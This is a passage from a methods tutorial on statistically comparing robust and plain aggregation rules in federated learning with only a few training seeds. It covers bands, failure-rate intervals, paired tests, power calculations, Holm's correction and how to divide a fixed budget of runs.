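Each point on the lower edge comes from a different run, although the edge looks like a single run that was poor throughout. The three runs were about equally good on average. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, highlight the highest accuracy over all seeds at each training step, and the points on that curve likewise come from different runs. They also draw every run as a thin line, so readers can check which run the highlighted curve follows.

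The mean line, by contrast, can make training look too smooth. Suppose that three runs stay at 80%, except that each falls briefly to 50% at a different round. The mean never drops below (80 + 80 + 50)/3 = 70%, although every run fell to 50%. Epidemiologists face a similar problem with sets of simulated outbreaks, as the title of *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* (2020) indicates.

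The probabilities derived above apply to one round at a time. A five-run band contains the median with probability 93.75% at any given round, but if the results at ten rounds varied independently, it would contain the median at all ten only 52% of the time. In practice, successive rounds give similar results, so the true probability for a whole curve lies between these two.

For the same reason, separation at a round chosen after looking at the curves is weaker evidence than separation at the planned final round. If two rules are equally good and their results vary independently across ten rounds, the bands separate in at least one round 7.7% of the time with five runs per rule, and 65% of the time with three.

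### When the minimum matters most

A hospital group that trains a model once gets the result of a single run, which may be far from the average. Users therefore need to know if a rule occasionally collapses, and the minimum shows this directly. For example, if five runs reach accuracies of 80, 80, 80, 80 and 10%, the minimum is the collapsed run's 10%. The mean is 66%, which is far from every run, and its 95% confidence interval spans 27% to 105%, which includes impossible accuracies but leaves out the collapsed run.

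Averages that leave out extreme results are especially unsuitable here. The interquartile mean, for example, drops the highest and lowest quarters of the runs. In this case, dropping one run at each end gives 80% and hides the collapse. Trimming updates during training can protect a model from a corrupted one, but trimming the results can hide a failure of that protection. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* reports rare, catastrophic failures of one widely used learning algorithm on nearly every task tested, and warns that removing those runs would mean ignoring the algorithm's shortcomings.

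The minimum, like the worst-attack score, tends to fall as more results are added. If results are normally distributed, it is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean with three runs and 1.54 below with ten. Two rules' minima are therefore comparable only if both come from the same number of runs.

A good minimum is also weak evidence against rare failures. In one task in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, about 5% of runs performed very badly, and a set of ten runs would include none of these about 60% of the time.

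If a share p of all possible runs fail, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval for p is the value at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

For five runs this gives 52%, so a rule that fails in half of all runs could still complete five without a failure by chance.

| Failures observed | 95% interval for the failure rate |
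|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0–71% |
| 0 of 5 | 0–52% |
| 1 of 5 | 0.5–72% |
| 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| 0 of 20 | 0–17% |

The upper limit falls below 5% only after 72 runs without a failure. Few experimenters can do that many runs for every cell, but they can at least write "no failures in five runs" instead of "the rule does not fail".

A difference in failure counts can also arise by chance. Suppose averaging collapses in two of its five runs and the robust rule in none of its five. If any two of the ten runs were equally likely to be the ones that collapsed, the probability that both were averaging's would be 10/45, or 22%, so this is weak evidence that the robust rule collapses less often. If averaging instead collapses in all five runs and the robust rule in none, the probability that all five collapses were averaging's by chance is 1/252, or 0.4%.

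### Plotting every run

With three, five or ten runs, it is usually best to plot every result as a separate point. A band drawn from five runs shows only the lowest and highest results, not how the other three are spread between them. The results 77, 77, 80, 83 and 83% have the same band and mean as the first example, but they fall mostly into two groups. The results 77, 83, 83, 83 and 83% also have the same band, but four of the runs agree and one is lower.

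Such groups occur in practice. Mao and colleagues trained a language model on arithmetic problems while assigning the rewards at random. Accuracy started at 13.5% and rose by a mean of 26.8 points across eight runs. Four of the runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the average change in the other four was between about −6 and +4 points. The mean final accuracy of 40.3% lies between the two groups. A min–max band would show that results varied widely, but not that about half the runs had hardly improved.

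The experimenter can plot the two rules' final accuracies side by side and join the points that share a seed. In case A above, all five lines would slope gently upwards, while in case B some would rise and others fall. For learning curves, the experimenter can draw each run as a thin line and their mean or median as a thicker one. If ten or more lines become hard to follow, a separate panel can show the final results as points.

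The plot should also include collapsed runs, with a distinct symbol for any that produced no usable model. Publishing a file of each run's result and seed lets readers calculate whichever interval they need.

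## How large a difference can a few runs detect?

A statistical test on paired seeds measures how easily the seed-by-seed differences could arise between two equally good rules. With three to five seeds, the usual methods can give conflicting answers on the same data. A few runs are normally enough to establish a 40-point collapse but seldom a one-point gain.

### Five differences and three methods

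Suppose a robust rule's accuracy minus that of averaging, in percentage points on five shared seeds, is

−0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 2.2.

The mean difference is 1.0 point. The paired t interval also needs the standard deviation of the differences:

s = √((1.2² + 0.4² + 0² + 0.4² + 1.2²)/(5 − 1)) = √0.8 = 0.89 points.

The standard error is 0.89/√5 = 0.40 points. With the multiplier 2.776 for five differences, the 95% interval is 1.0 ± 1.11, or −0.11 to 2.11 points, which includes zero. The matching t-test divides the mean by its standard error (1.0/0.40 = 2.5) and gives a p-value of 0.067, which is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the true difference were zero. Researchers usually call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

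The sign-flip test assumes that if the rules were interchangeable, each difference could equally well have had the opposite sign. Five differences have 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs. The observed differences add up to 5.0, and the only other combination with a sum at least that high is all positive (5.4). Reversing every sign in these two combinations gives −5.0 and −5.4. Four of the 32 combinations are therefore at least as extreme as the observed one, so the two-sided p-value is 4/32 = 0.125. According to *Multiple testing* (2026), the statistician Ronald Fisher first proposed this test and applied it to Charles Darwin's measurements of paired maize plants. Darwin had 15 pairs, which have 32,768 combinations of signs.

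The bootstrap draws five values at random from the five differences, allowing repeats, and calculates their mean. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely draws, few enough for a computer to list them all. The middle 95% of their means lie between 0.28 and 1.72 points, and only six draws have a mean below zero.

| Method | Result | Conclusion at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t | −0.11 to 2.11 points, p = 0.067 | narrowly not significant |
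| Sign-flip | p = 0.125 | not significant |
| Bootstrap | 0.28 to 1.72 points | apparently significant |

These results would let an experimenter report either a win or no win, which is another reason to choose the analysis in advance.

### Why the answers differ

The sign-flip test is coarse because it only counts combinations of signs. Its smallest two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ, which occurs when all n differences have the same sign. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) proves this limit, and proves that the test keeps its error rate at any sample size if its assumption holds.

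| Pairs | Smallest two-sided sign-flip p-value | Half-width of the 95% t interval, in standard deviations of the differences |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.48 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 1.24 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.72 |

With five pairs, the two-sided test cannot reach p = 0.05, even if the robust rule wins by 40 points on every seed. A one-sided test can reach 1/32 = 0.031, but it is valid only if the experimenter chose the direction in advance. With ten separate seeds, five per rule, a permutation test can reach 0.008, the probability of complete separation calculated earlier. Pairing therefore has a disadvantage in this kind of test too, because it raises the smallest p-value the test can reach.

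The t-test can give smaller p-values because it assumes more: that the differences are independent and roughly normally distributed. Five values are too few to check the shape of a distribution. The sign-flip test doesn't need normality, but it assumes either that the rules are exchangeable within each pair or that the differences are independent and symmetric about zero. Mao and colleagues point out that equal means alone are not enough.

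Rare collapses break this assumption. Suppose the robust rule gains 0.5 points on 95% of seeds and loses 9.5 points on the other 5%, so the true mean difference is zero. In 74% of six-seed experiments, every seed will show a gain, and the sign-flip test will give p = 0.031. The t-test and the bootstrap are no better, because six similar gains provide no information about the collapses.

The bootstrap treats the observed values as representative of the whole population of possible runs, which three to five values rarely are. No resampled mean can lie outside the range of the observed differences. With three differences, 1 in 27 resamples (3.7%) contains only the lowest value, so the usual 95% percentile interval runs from the minimum to the maximum. That range contains the true median only 75% of the time, and the same holds for the true mean if the differences are normally distributed. With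 five differences, the interval is typically about 63% as wide as the t interval and contains the true mean in roughly 85% of cases. The bootstrap interval is too narrow because it measures spread around the sample's own mean without correcting for the small sample, and because it lacks the larger multiplier that the t interval uses to allow for a poorly known spread.

Colas and colleagues took 42 real runs of a single algorithm, repeatedly drew two random groups from them and tested for a difference between the groups. Any difference detected was a false positive, because both groups came from the same algorithm. With small groups, the bootstrap gave false positives about 10% of the time instead of the nominal 5%. The rate for Welch's t-test, a version of the t-test for two separate groups with unequal variances, was only slightly above 5%. Colas and colleagues advise against using the bootstrap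 with fewer than 20 runs. Behbahani and colleagues, who had four seeds, use the bootstrap only to describe their runs. They write that an interval that excludes zero "indicates agreement across these runs, not population-level significance".

For three to five pairs, the t interval is usually the best main result, reported with the individual differences and the sign-flip p-value. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) does something similar in eight settings with three seeds each. It reports the paired mean difference, a t interval with the multiplier 4.303 and a sign test, and warns that the test's p-value cannot fall below 0.25.

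### A collapse of 40 points and a gain of one

If averaging collapses under an attack and the robust rule leads by 36, 40 and 44 points on three seeds, the standard deviation of the lead is 4 points and the 95% interval for its mean is 40 ± 9.9. The interval is far above zero even with the very large multiplier for three runs.

If the mean lead is 1 point and the standard deviation of the differences is also 1 point, the interval is 1 ± 2.48 with three seeds and 1 ± 1.24 with five. Both intervals include zero. With ten seeds, the interval is 1 ± 0.72, which excludes zero.

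A large average difference is harder to establish when only some runs collapse. If averaging fails on two of five seeds, the differences might be 0, 0, 0, 40 and 40 points. Their mean is 16, but the t interval extends from −11 to 43. The interval also assumes normality, which is clearly wrong here. The failure counts described earlier suit such runs better.

### A formula for the number of seeds

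The power of a test is the probability that it finds a difference of a given size. Let Δ be the true mean difference and σd the standard deviation of the differences across seeds. The average of n differences has a standard error of σd/√n. For a large sample, it must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. To get that far in 80% of experiments, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors away, so

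Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σd/√n, and therefore n = 7.85 × σd²/Δ².

Small samples need the larger t multiplier. Adding about two pairs (more exactly 1.92) corrects for this reasonably well, but an exact power calculation is safer with fewer than about five pairs.

| True difference | Pairs needed if σd = 1 point | Pairs needed if σd = 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 3 | 4 |
| 1 point | 10 | 34 |
| 0.5 points | 34 | 128 |

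Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of seeds needed. If σd and the true gain are both 1 point, a paired t-test detects the gain in about 18% of experiments with three seeds, 40% with five and 80% with ten.

Because power is low with only a few seeds, small gains that reach significance are also likely to be exaggerated. With five pairs, the mean gain must exceed 1.24 observed standard deviations to be significant. If the true gain and the true standard deviation are both 1 point, and the observed standard deviation happens to equal the true one, the gain reaches significance only when the runs overestimate it by at least 24%.

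The formula needs σd, which the experimenter has to estimate from a pilot or earlier work. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten seeds, while Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs. With five pilot pairs and normally distributed differences, the 95% interval for σd runs from 0.60 to 2.87 times the observed value, so the required number of seeds could be from about a third to about eight times the calculated number. With 20 pairs, that range narrows to between about 0.6 and 2.1 times the calculated number. The 2026 paper also recommends setting Δ to the smallest improvement the experimenter would care about. The difference observed in the pilot is a poor choice for Δ because it may be large by luck.

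Colas and colleagues show that a pilot that underestimates the standard deviation can lead to too few runs. In one of their examples with two separate groups, the correct standard deviation leads to 17 runs per algorithm, but an estimate 40% too low leads to seven.

They also ran a power analysis on two versions of a learning algorithm for a simulated running robot. With five seeds each, the versions scored 3,523 and 4,905 on average. Welch's test gave p = 0.1, while the bootstrap interval excluded zero. They calculated that a one-sided test would miss a true difference of this size 51% of the time with five seeds and 19% of the time with ten. A two-sided test would miss it more often. With ten seeds, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323 and the p-value fell to 0.0037. The difference was probably real, and the first experiment was too small to detect it reliably.

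### Gains of one or two points with three seeds

*When +1% Is Not Enough* proposes a strict protocol for evaluating small improvements. An experimenter may claim a significant gain only if a bootstrap interval for the paired differences, corrected for bias and skewness, lies above zero and the sign-flip p-value is below 0.05. The paper tests the protocol with three paired seeds on ordinary image classification, image classification with noisy training labels, and news headline classification by topic. Each test compares a baseline with two modified versions, one with slightly softened training labels and one with the same softening plus more varied training examples.

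| Task and change | Mean gain (points) | Bootstrap interval | Sign-flip p | Welch's p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | 1.82 | 0.37 to 2.62 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 0.93 | 0.32 to 1.47 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Noisy labels, small | 1.02 | −1.26 to 2.25 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Noisy labels, larger | 0.93 | 0.35 to 1.41 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| News, small | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| News, larger | 1.03 | 0.76 to 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.003 |

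Five of the six bootstrap intervals exclude zero, and Welch's test finds two significant gains, but the protocol accepts none. It could not have accepted any result, although the study presents this caution as a strength. Three pairs cannot give a sign-flip p-value below 0.25, so even a gain of 50 points on every seed would have failed. (The values of 0.24 arise because the program samples the signs at random instead of listing all eight combinations.) We can therefore infer little about the strength of the evidence from the refusals, and the larger change on the news task may well be a real improvement.

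The study also suggests that the protocol can detect moderate gains with five or more seeds, but a two-sided test at the 5% level needs at least six. Its tests with no improvement don't measure how often the protocol raises a false alarm, because they compared identical programs on identical seeds, so every difference was exactly zero. Colas and colleagues' comparison of different runs of one algorithm is a much better check of the false alarm rate.

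### Five seeds in a federated study

*MedFL-Stress* (Naseer, Azhar and Butt, 2026) reports a comparison closer to the choice of an aggregation rule. Four simulated hospitals trained a model to outline brain tumours on scans. The researchers altered the scans at three hospitals to imitate different scanners, but no hospital sent corrupted updates. They compared averaging with FedProx, q-FedAvg (which gives more weight to hospitals where the model has a higher loss) and FedBN (in which each hospital keeps its own statistics for rescaling signals inside the network). They ran every method on the same five seeds. The Dice coefficient measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines from 0 to 1, and the main score was its value at the hospital where it was lowest. Averaging scored 0.502.

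| Method | Lowest hospital's score | Difference from averaging | Paired t-test | Approximate 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedProx | 0.487 | −0.015 | p = 0.019 | −0.026 to −0.004 |
| q-FedAvg | 0.508 | +0.006 | p = 0.436 | −0.013 to 0.025 |
| FedBN | 0.497 | −0.005 | p = 0.655 | −0.034 to 0.024 |

The intervals in the last column were calculated from the rounded means and p-values. For q-FedAvg, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 0.013 to a gain four times the observed one. Naseer and colleagues rightly call its lead promising but unconfirmed. If the true gain is 0.006 and the spread of the differences stays the same, confirming it would take about 55 seeds.

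The FedProx result is reasonably good evidence, but it depends on assuming normality, since a sign-flip test on five pairs cannot give a p-value below 0.0625. Naseer and colleagues also report no correction for making three comparisons. FedProx was again the worst method in a separate run with all the training data (0.560 against 0.592 for averaging), which supports the finding, though that run used only one seed.

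### When more test data help more than more seeds

More seeds reduce only the uncertainty that comes from training. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) separated this from the uncertainty that comes from testing. He trained agents with and without a memory to find a red ball in small grid worlds, using the same 30 seeds for each kind, and tested every trained agent on the same 64 maps. He then repeated the tests three times with new random choices of action. The agents with a memory succeeded in 84.0% of tests and those without in 58.9%.

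For a paired comparison on these 64 maps, the variance of one seed's difference is

V = V_seed + V_seed×map/M + V_noise/(M × R),

where M is the number of maps and R the number of tests per map. V_seed reflects real differences between seeds, V_seed×map the fact that different seeds find different maps hard, and V_noise the luck of a single test. Putting V in place of σd² in the formula above, Reveron-Fonseca calculated that 3 seeds would detect a difference of 20 points, 11 seeds one of 10 points and 43 seeds one of 5 points.

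These figures leave out the small-sample correction, which raises the three of them to about 5, 13 and 45. The uncorrected figures imply that σd is about 11.7 points, in which case a paired t-test with three seeds would detect a 20-point difference only about 38% of the time.

Testing each agent three times instead of once reduces the number of seeds needed only from 43 to 36, because most of the variance comes from the seeds themselves. Repeated testing helps more with a yes-or-no score that records whether an agent ever reached a target success rate, because about 76% of the variance in that score was luck in testing. When Reveron-Fonseca repeated the tests on saved models, the score changed for 8 of the 30 agents with a memory. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of successful runs would take 93 seeds with one test and 46 with three. This sensitivity to luck in testing is a good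 reason not to reduce a learning curve to whether the model reached a target accuracy.

Generalizing the result to new maps adds a term, V_map/M, to the variance of the average difference, where M is the number of maps tested. Adding seeds does not shrink this term, because every seed is run on the same maps. With 64 maps, estimating the difference to within 5 points takes 21 seeds if the claim covers only those maps, but 178 if it covers new ones. The published figures imply that testing on 128 maps would reduce the 178 seeds to about 38.

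In a comparison of aggregation rules, the test images or patients take the place of the maps. Suppose we test two trained models on 400 patients, and exactly one model is right for 10% of the patients. If the accuracy gap is small, its standard error due to the choice of patients is about √(0.10/400) = 1.6 percentage points. Training with more seeds averages out the disagreements that change from run to run, but not those that recur on the same patients. A hospital that wants to detect a 1-point gain for future patients may need a larger test set before it needs more runs.

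### Showing that a robust rule is no worse

A small or noisy experiment will usually find no significant difference between rules, so finding none on clean data does not establish that a robust rule is no worse. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026) notes that its own three seeds can rule out a large effect but cannot show that there is no effect.

The experimenter instead tests whether the loss is smaller than a margin set in advance. That margin should come from the decision at stake. In a case study with two runs per method, *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) sets a margin of 0.01 in AUROC, a score for how well a model separates two groups. The paper's reason is that a smaller gain would not justify the extra work of the more complicated method. The paired equivalence test gave p = 0.28, so the two runs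 did not establish equivalence.

Take a margin of 0.5 points and five invented clean-data differences (robust rule minus averaging) of −0.9, −0.4, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4 points:

1. The mean is −0.2 points, the standard deviation 0.495 and the standard error 0.22.
2. An ordinary t-test gives p = 0.42, so the difference is not significant.
3. The one-sided 95% limit uses the multiplier 2.132 and is −0.2 − 2.132 × 0.22 = −0.67 points.
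4. This is below −0.5, so a loss larger than the margin remains plausible.

The experiment has shown neither that the robust rule is worse nor that it is acceptable. If ten seeds gave the same mean and standard deviation, the standard error would be 0.157, the multiplier 1.833 and the limit −0.49 points, so the robust rule would narrowly pass.

A claim that the two rules are equivalent also needs the same test on the other side, to rule out a gain of more than 0.5 points. Running both tests at the 5% level is the same as checking that the whole 90% interval lies between −0.5 and 0.5. With ten seeds the interval runs from −0.49 to 0.09, so the equivalence claim would pass too.

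For the one-sided claim that a rule loses less than the margin M, 80% power requires about 6.18σd²/(M − L)² pairs, plus one or two, where L is the true loss. The number of pairs rises quickly as L approaches M. If σd and M are both 0.5 points, the claim needs 8 seeds when the true loss is zero and 19 when it is 0.2 points.

A pilot can be too small to show either that a method helps or that it doesn't. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports paired differences of 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 from three seeds. All three are positive, but the t interval for their mean runs from −0.023 to 0.069. The paper concludes that this interval is too wide to rule out a practically important benefit. It recommends that a confirmatory study fix the smallest effect of interest before anyone looks at the final results.

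With enough runs, a difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. In a later part of his study, Reveron-Fonseca compared the network with memory to one without memory that received the elapsed time as an extra input. On 20 seeds, the network with memory led by 3.3 points (95% interval 0.9 to 6.0, uncorrected p = 0.021). He had decided beforehand that only a lead of at least 15 points would support his hypothesis about network size, so he rejected the hypothesis.

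### The chance of winning a single run

Bouthillier and colleagues propose comparing two methods by how often A would beat B if each ran once, which does not require a margin in accuracy points. They estimate this as the fraction of paired runs that A wins. A value of 0.5 means that neither method has an advantage, and they recommend requiring at least 0.75. They chose this threshold because it separated random variation from typical published improvements on their five tasks, so it is a convention, and other fields may need a different one.

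If the paired differences are normally distributed, A wins with probability Φ(Δ/σd), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The threshold of 0.75 then corresponds to a mean advantage of 0.67σd. A mean advantage of one σd gives a probability of 0.84.

The decision uses a 95% bootstrap interval for the probability:

| Interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| the lower end is at or below 0.5 | chance could explain the result |
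| the upper end is at or below 0.75 | any advantage is too small to matter |
| the lower end is above 0.5 and the upper end above 0.75 | A is better |

They calculate the number of runs per method from

N ≥ ((1.645 + 1.645)/(√6 × (0.75 − 0.5)))² = 28.9,

which gives 29 runs. The two values of 1.645 correspond to error rates of 5%, one for declaring a winner when the methods are equal and one for missing a true probability of 0.75. With a threshold of 0.6, N would be 181.

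This figure is probably too low for the paired version. The formula is for a test that compares every run of A with every run of B, but the proposed estimate compares each run of A only with its partner. With 29 pairs, A must win at least 20 to be significant in a one-sided sign test at the 5% level. If A's true probability of winning a pair is 0.75, this happens about 83% of the time, not 95%. The corresponding formula for a sign test gives 44 pairs.

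In simulations with 50 runs per method, the criterion had a false-positive rate of about 5% and missed about 30% of the advantages it was meant to find. A test that required the difference between two averages to exceed a fixed threshold, set to match typical published gains, missed about 90% of them. Comparing one run of each method missed about 75% and had a false-positive rate of about 10%.

Three or five runs are still too few, even with this criterion. In the first example of this section, the robust rule won four of five seeds, an estimate of 0.8. The bootstrap interval runs from 0.4 to 1.0, so chance could explain the result. If a rule wins three out of three, every bootstrap draw also contains only wins, so the interval is 1.0 to 1.0. The rule then meets the criterion, although it would win all three seeds 12.5% of the time if the two rules were equally good. Bouthillier and colleagues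 recommend this bootstrap only for probabilities below 0.95, which excludes such cases.

The probability of winning suits a team that will train one model once, but it doesn't measure the size of the wins and losses. In the earlier example, the rule gains 0.5 points on 95% of seeds and loses 9.5 on the rest, so its probability of winning is 0.95 but its average advantage is zero. A hospital might well prefer averaging in that case, so reports that use this criterion also need to give the mean difference and the worst run.

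## How can a fixed budget of runs be divided?

When the number of runs is fixed, adding seeds to one cell (a combination of task, attack and corruption rate) means testing fewer cells. Suppose a team has 160 runs of equal cost and wants to compare averaging with one robust rule on one task. Five non-zero corruption rates under three attacks make 15 cells, and the clean cell makes 16. With two rules and five shared seeds, the full grid takes 16 × 2 × 5 = 160 runs before any tuning. In a staged design, the team instead runs every cell with fewer seeds and then uses the remaining runs on three of the cells.

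### Two ways to use 160 runs

The staged design has four steps:

1. The team tries ten learning rates for each rule on clean data, with one seed (20 runs).
2. It screens all 16 cells by running both rules once in each, on another seed (32 runs).
3. It names three cells for the final comparison and writes down the test it will use.
4. It runs both rules on 18 new seeds in each of these cells (108 runs).

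In this table, σd is again the standard deviation of the paired differences across seeds. The "strictest threshold" is the threshold the smallest p-value must meet after the correction for multiple tests, which is explained below.

| | Full grid | Staged design |
|---|---|---|
| Total runs, including 20 for tuning | 180 | 160 |
| Seeds in the final comparison | 5 in each of 16 cells | 18 in each of 3 cells |
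| Strictest threshold | 0.0031 | 0.0167 |
| True difference that a t-test finds 80% of the time at this threshold | about 3.6σd | about 0.8σd |
| Upper 95% limit for a rule's failure rate if no run in a cell fails | 52% | 19% |

The full grid shows the shape of both curves and can establish large collapses in many cells. It suits a first study of a new rule, when nobody knows where the rule fails. The staged design can establish differences of about one standard deviation, but only in the three chosen cells. Each of the other 13 cells gets one pair of runs, which can reveal a total collapse or an attack that has no effect but can't rank two similar rules.

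The team should choose the three cells based on the questions it wants to answer. A sensible choice is the clean cell, the cell nearest to where the curves seem to cross, and the cell with the most damaging attack at the highest plausible corruption rate. One screening run may identify the wrong attack as the most damaging, so the team should name the attack in its final claim and not call it the worst case.

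Mao and colleagues concentrated their runs in a similar way in one experiment with language models. They trained two versions of a model on answers from two sources and ran each of the four combinations 16 times, with matched starting weights, answers and rewards. These 64 runs would have covered only six cells of the full grid.

### Sixteen tests instead of one

If the rules are equally good in all 16 cells and the cells are independent, testing each cell at the 5% level will produce at least one false difference in 1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56% of experiments. The team might then report that the robust rule wins "under label errors at 10%" when the difference there was due to chance.

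Holm's correction (1979) limits the chance of any false finding across all the cells to 5%. The team sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/16 = 0.0031, the next with 0.05/15 = 0.0033, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and counts only the earlier ones as significant. If the four smallest are 0.0001, 0.0030, 0.0040 and 0.0200, only the first two are significant, because 0.0040 exceeds 0.05/14 = 0.0036.

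To see why this works, suppose k cells have no true difference. The chance that at least one of them has a p-value below 0.05/k is at most 5%. When the procedure first reaches one of these cells, all k are still on the list, so the threshold is no higher than 0.05/k. The cells do not need to be independent for this argument to hold, which matters here because they all share the same seeds.

The correction is a problem for the sign-flip test because the smallest two-sided p-value it can give with n pairs is 2/2ⁿ, which can be above the corrected threshold when n is small. The table gives the fewest seeds the test needs before it can meet the strictest threshold.

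| Cells tested | Strictest threshold | Seeds needed | Runs for two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0500 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.0167 | 7 | 42 |
| 6 | 0.0083 | 8 | 96 |
| 12 | 0.0042 | 9 | 216 |
| 16 | 0.0031 | 10 | 320 |

With five seeds, the robust rule could win all 80 paired comparisons in the full grid without a significant result in any cell. If the team names three cells in advance, seven seeds are enough, but only if the robust rule wins on every seed. The team needs more seeds to allow for some losses, which is one reason to use 18.

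With five seeds, a paired t-test meets the threshold of 0.0031 only if the mean difference is at least 2.85 times the observed standard deviation of the differences. A lead of 40 points with a standard deviation of 4 is easily large enough. If the true gain is one σd, the test meets that threshold in about 5% of experiments. In the staged design, where the threshold is 0.0167, it does so in about 93% of experiments for the same gain.

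Adding a second robust rule to the full grid takes only 80 more runs, because the runs with averaging can be used in both comparisons. But it doubles the number of tests to 32, and the sign-flip test then needs 11 seeds.

### Why the final test needs new seeds

Suppose the rules are equally good everywhere, and the team picks the three cells with the smallest p-values in the full grid of 16. If it reports t-tests on the same five seeds and corrects for only three tests, although it looked at 16, it will make at least one false claim in 1 − (1 − 0.05/3)¹⁶ = 24% of experiments, assuming independent cells. If it tests the three cells on new seeds instead, with the same correction, the error rate is at most 5%, because luck in the earlier runs has no effect on the later ones.

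Reusing the screening runs in the final average also exaggerates the gain, just as including the tuning seed does. Even with no true difference, the three largest of 16 independent screening differences average about 1.35σd. Including them would add 0.27σd to the reported gain with five seeds and 0.07σd with 18. Avoiding this takes only one extra pair of runs per cell.

The new seeds should not have been used anywhere earlier in the study, including in tuning. A seed may produce the same split of data among devices in every cell, so a split that favoured the robust rule in one screened cell could favour it again in another.

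### One summary per seed

If every seed covers the whole sweep, the team can average each seed's 16 differences and test the five averages. This tests only whether the robust rule is better on average over the sweep, so it needs no correction for multiple tests.

The average is usually more precise than the result in one cell. If each cell's difference has standard deviation σd and any two cells have correlation c, the average of 16 has variance

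σd² × (1 + 15c)/16.

With c = 0.3, its standard deviation is 0.59σd, so the 95% interval from five seeds extends about 0.73σd on each side, compared with 1.24σd for a single cell. The 80 paired differences are not 80 independent observations, because they come from only five seeds.

The team needs a sixth seed for the sign-flip test. It can stay within the budget by dropping one corruption rate, which leaves 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 cells and 13 × 2 × 6 = 156 runs.

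The disadvantage is that an average can hide a crossing of the curves. In this invented example, the robust rule's advantage under one attack rises with the corruption rate:

| Corruption rate | 0 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust rule minus averaging (points) | −2 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Judging by the average, the choice of rule makes no difference, although it matters at nearly every rate. A single cell can also make an average positive. If the robust rule loses one point in 15 cells and gains 40 in the sixteenth, its average advantage is about 1.6 points.

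The team could also summarize the results by the slope of the difference against the corruption rate, which in the table is about 1.8 points for every ten percentage points of corruption. A positive slope shows that the robust rule's relative performance improves as corruption rises, but not that the curves cross. To show a crossing, the team needs to show that the robust rule does worse at a low rate and better at a high one. With Holm's correction for these two tests, the sign-flip test needs at least seven seeds.

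A plain average also gives each of the 16 cells the same weight, so clean data count for only a sixteenth of the result. A hospital group that expects clean data most of the time should choose other weights before the runs start.

### Adding seeds, rates or tasks

More seeds are the best use of extra runs when the question concerns one known cell and the interval there includes both zero and a difference large enough to affect the decision. More seeds help less if the interval already lies entirely on one side of the margin.

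Testing more corruption rates helps when the ranking changes between two widely spaced rates. If the robust rule trails by one point at 5% and leads by three at 20%, linear interpolation puts the crossing near 9%. A test at 10% would then be valuable to a user who expects a rate in that range, and screening it takes two runs per attack. If both curves are flat between 5% and 20%, testing another rate in between would add little.

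More tasks are necessary for a claim about the rules in general, because the true advantage may differ from task to task. Suppose it varies between tasks with a standard deviation of one point, and σd is also one point. With K tasks and n seeds per task, the average advantage has a standard error of

√(1/K + 1/(Kn)).

Each task also needs its own tuning. If that takes 20 runs per task and the team tests one cell in each, 160 runs allow these designs:

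| Tasks | Seeds per task | Runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 160 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 30 | 160 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 10 | 160 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 3 | 156 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 1 | 154 | 0.53 |

Six tasks with three seeds each give a much better estimate of the general advantage than one task with 70 seeds. But three seeds are too few to learn much about any single task, and a hospital that wants to know which rule suits its own patients gains nothing from the extra tasks. The formula also treats the tasks as a random sample of those that interest the reader, whereas researchers usually choose familiar datasets.

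### What benchmark software leaves to the user

Benchmark software can run a large grid automatically, but the user still has to design a fair comparison. ByzFL, a library by González and colleagues, reads the design from one configuration file. Its sample file lists four attacker counts (one to four, with ten honest devices), three degrees of similarity between the devices' data, two rules, two attacks and three training seeds, for a total of 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 144 runs.

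The sample compares the median with the trimmed mean but has no runs with averaging and no clean runs. Adding both would raise the total to 243 runs, if the clean runs are not repeated for each attack. The file sets a single learning rate, 0.1, for both rules.

ByzFL users choose the attacks, and each cell of the summary plot shows the lowest score across them. A short list of weak attacks therefore produces a high "worst-case" score. ByzFL also offers versions of two attacks that search for the strength that moves the rule's output farthest from the honest mean. These versions make the test harder for each rule, but the strength may then differ between rules, so a report should include the strength used for each. González and colleagues do not describe any confidence intervals or significance tests, or explain how the score combines the three seeds.

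The documentation for an early release of ByzFL, *Framework for Byzantine ML*, describes a setup in which the user gives a starting seed and a number of seeds, so changing the starting seed gives new seeds for a final test. Separate seeds control how data is split among devices. The number of attackers that the server guards against can differ from the true number, and the user can set aside part of the training data for validation. A script then chooses the best settings. The documentation does not specify whether it chooses them once per rule or again for each attack, so the user needs to check this before reporting the result as achievable by a real server.

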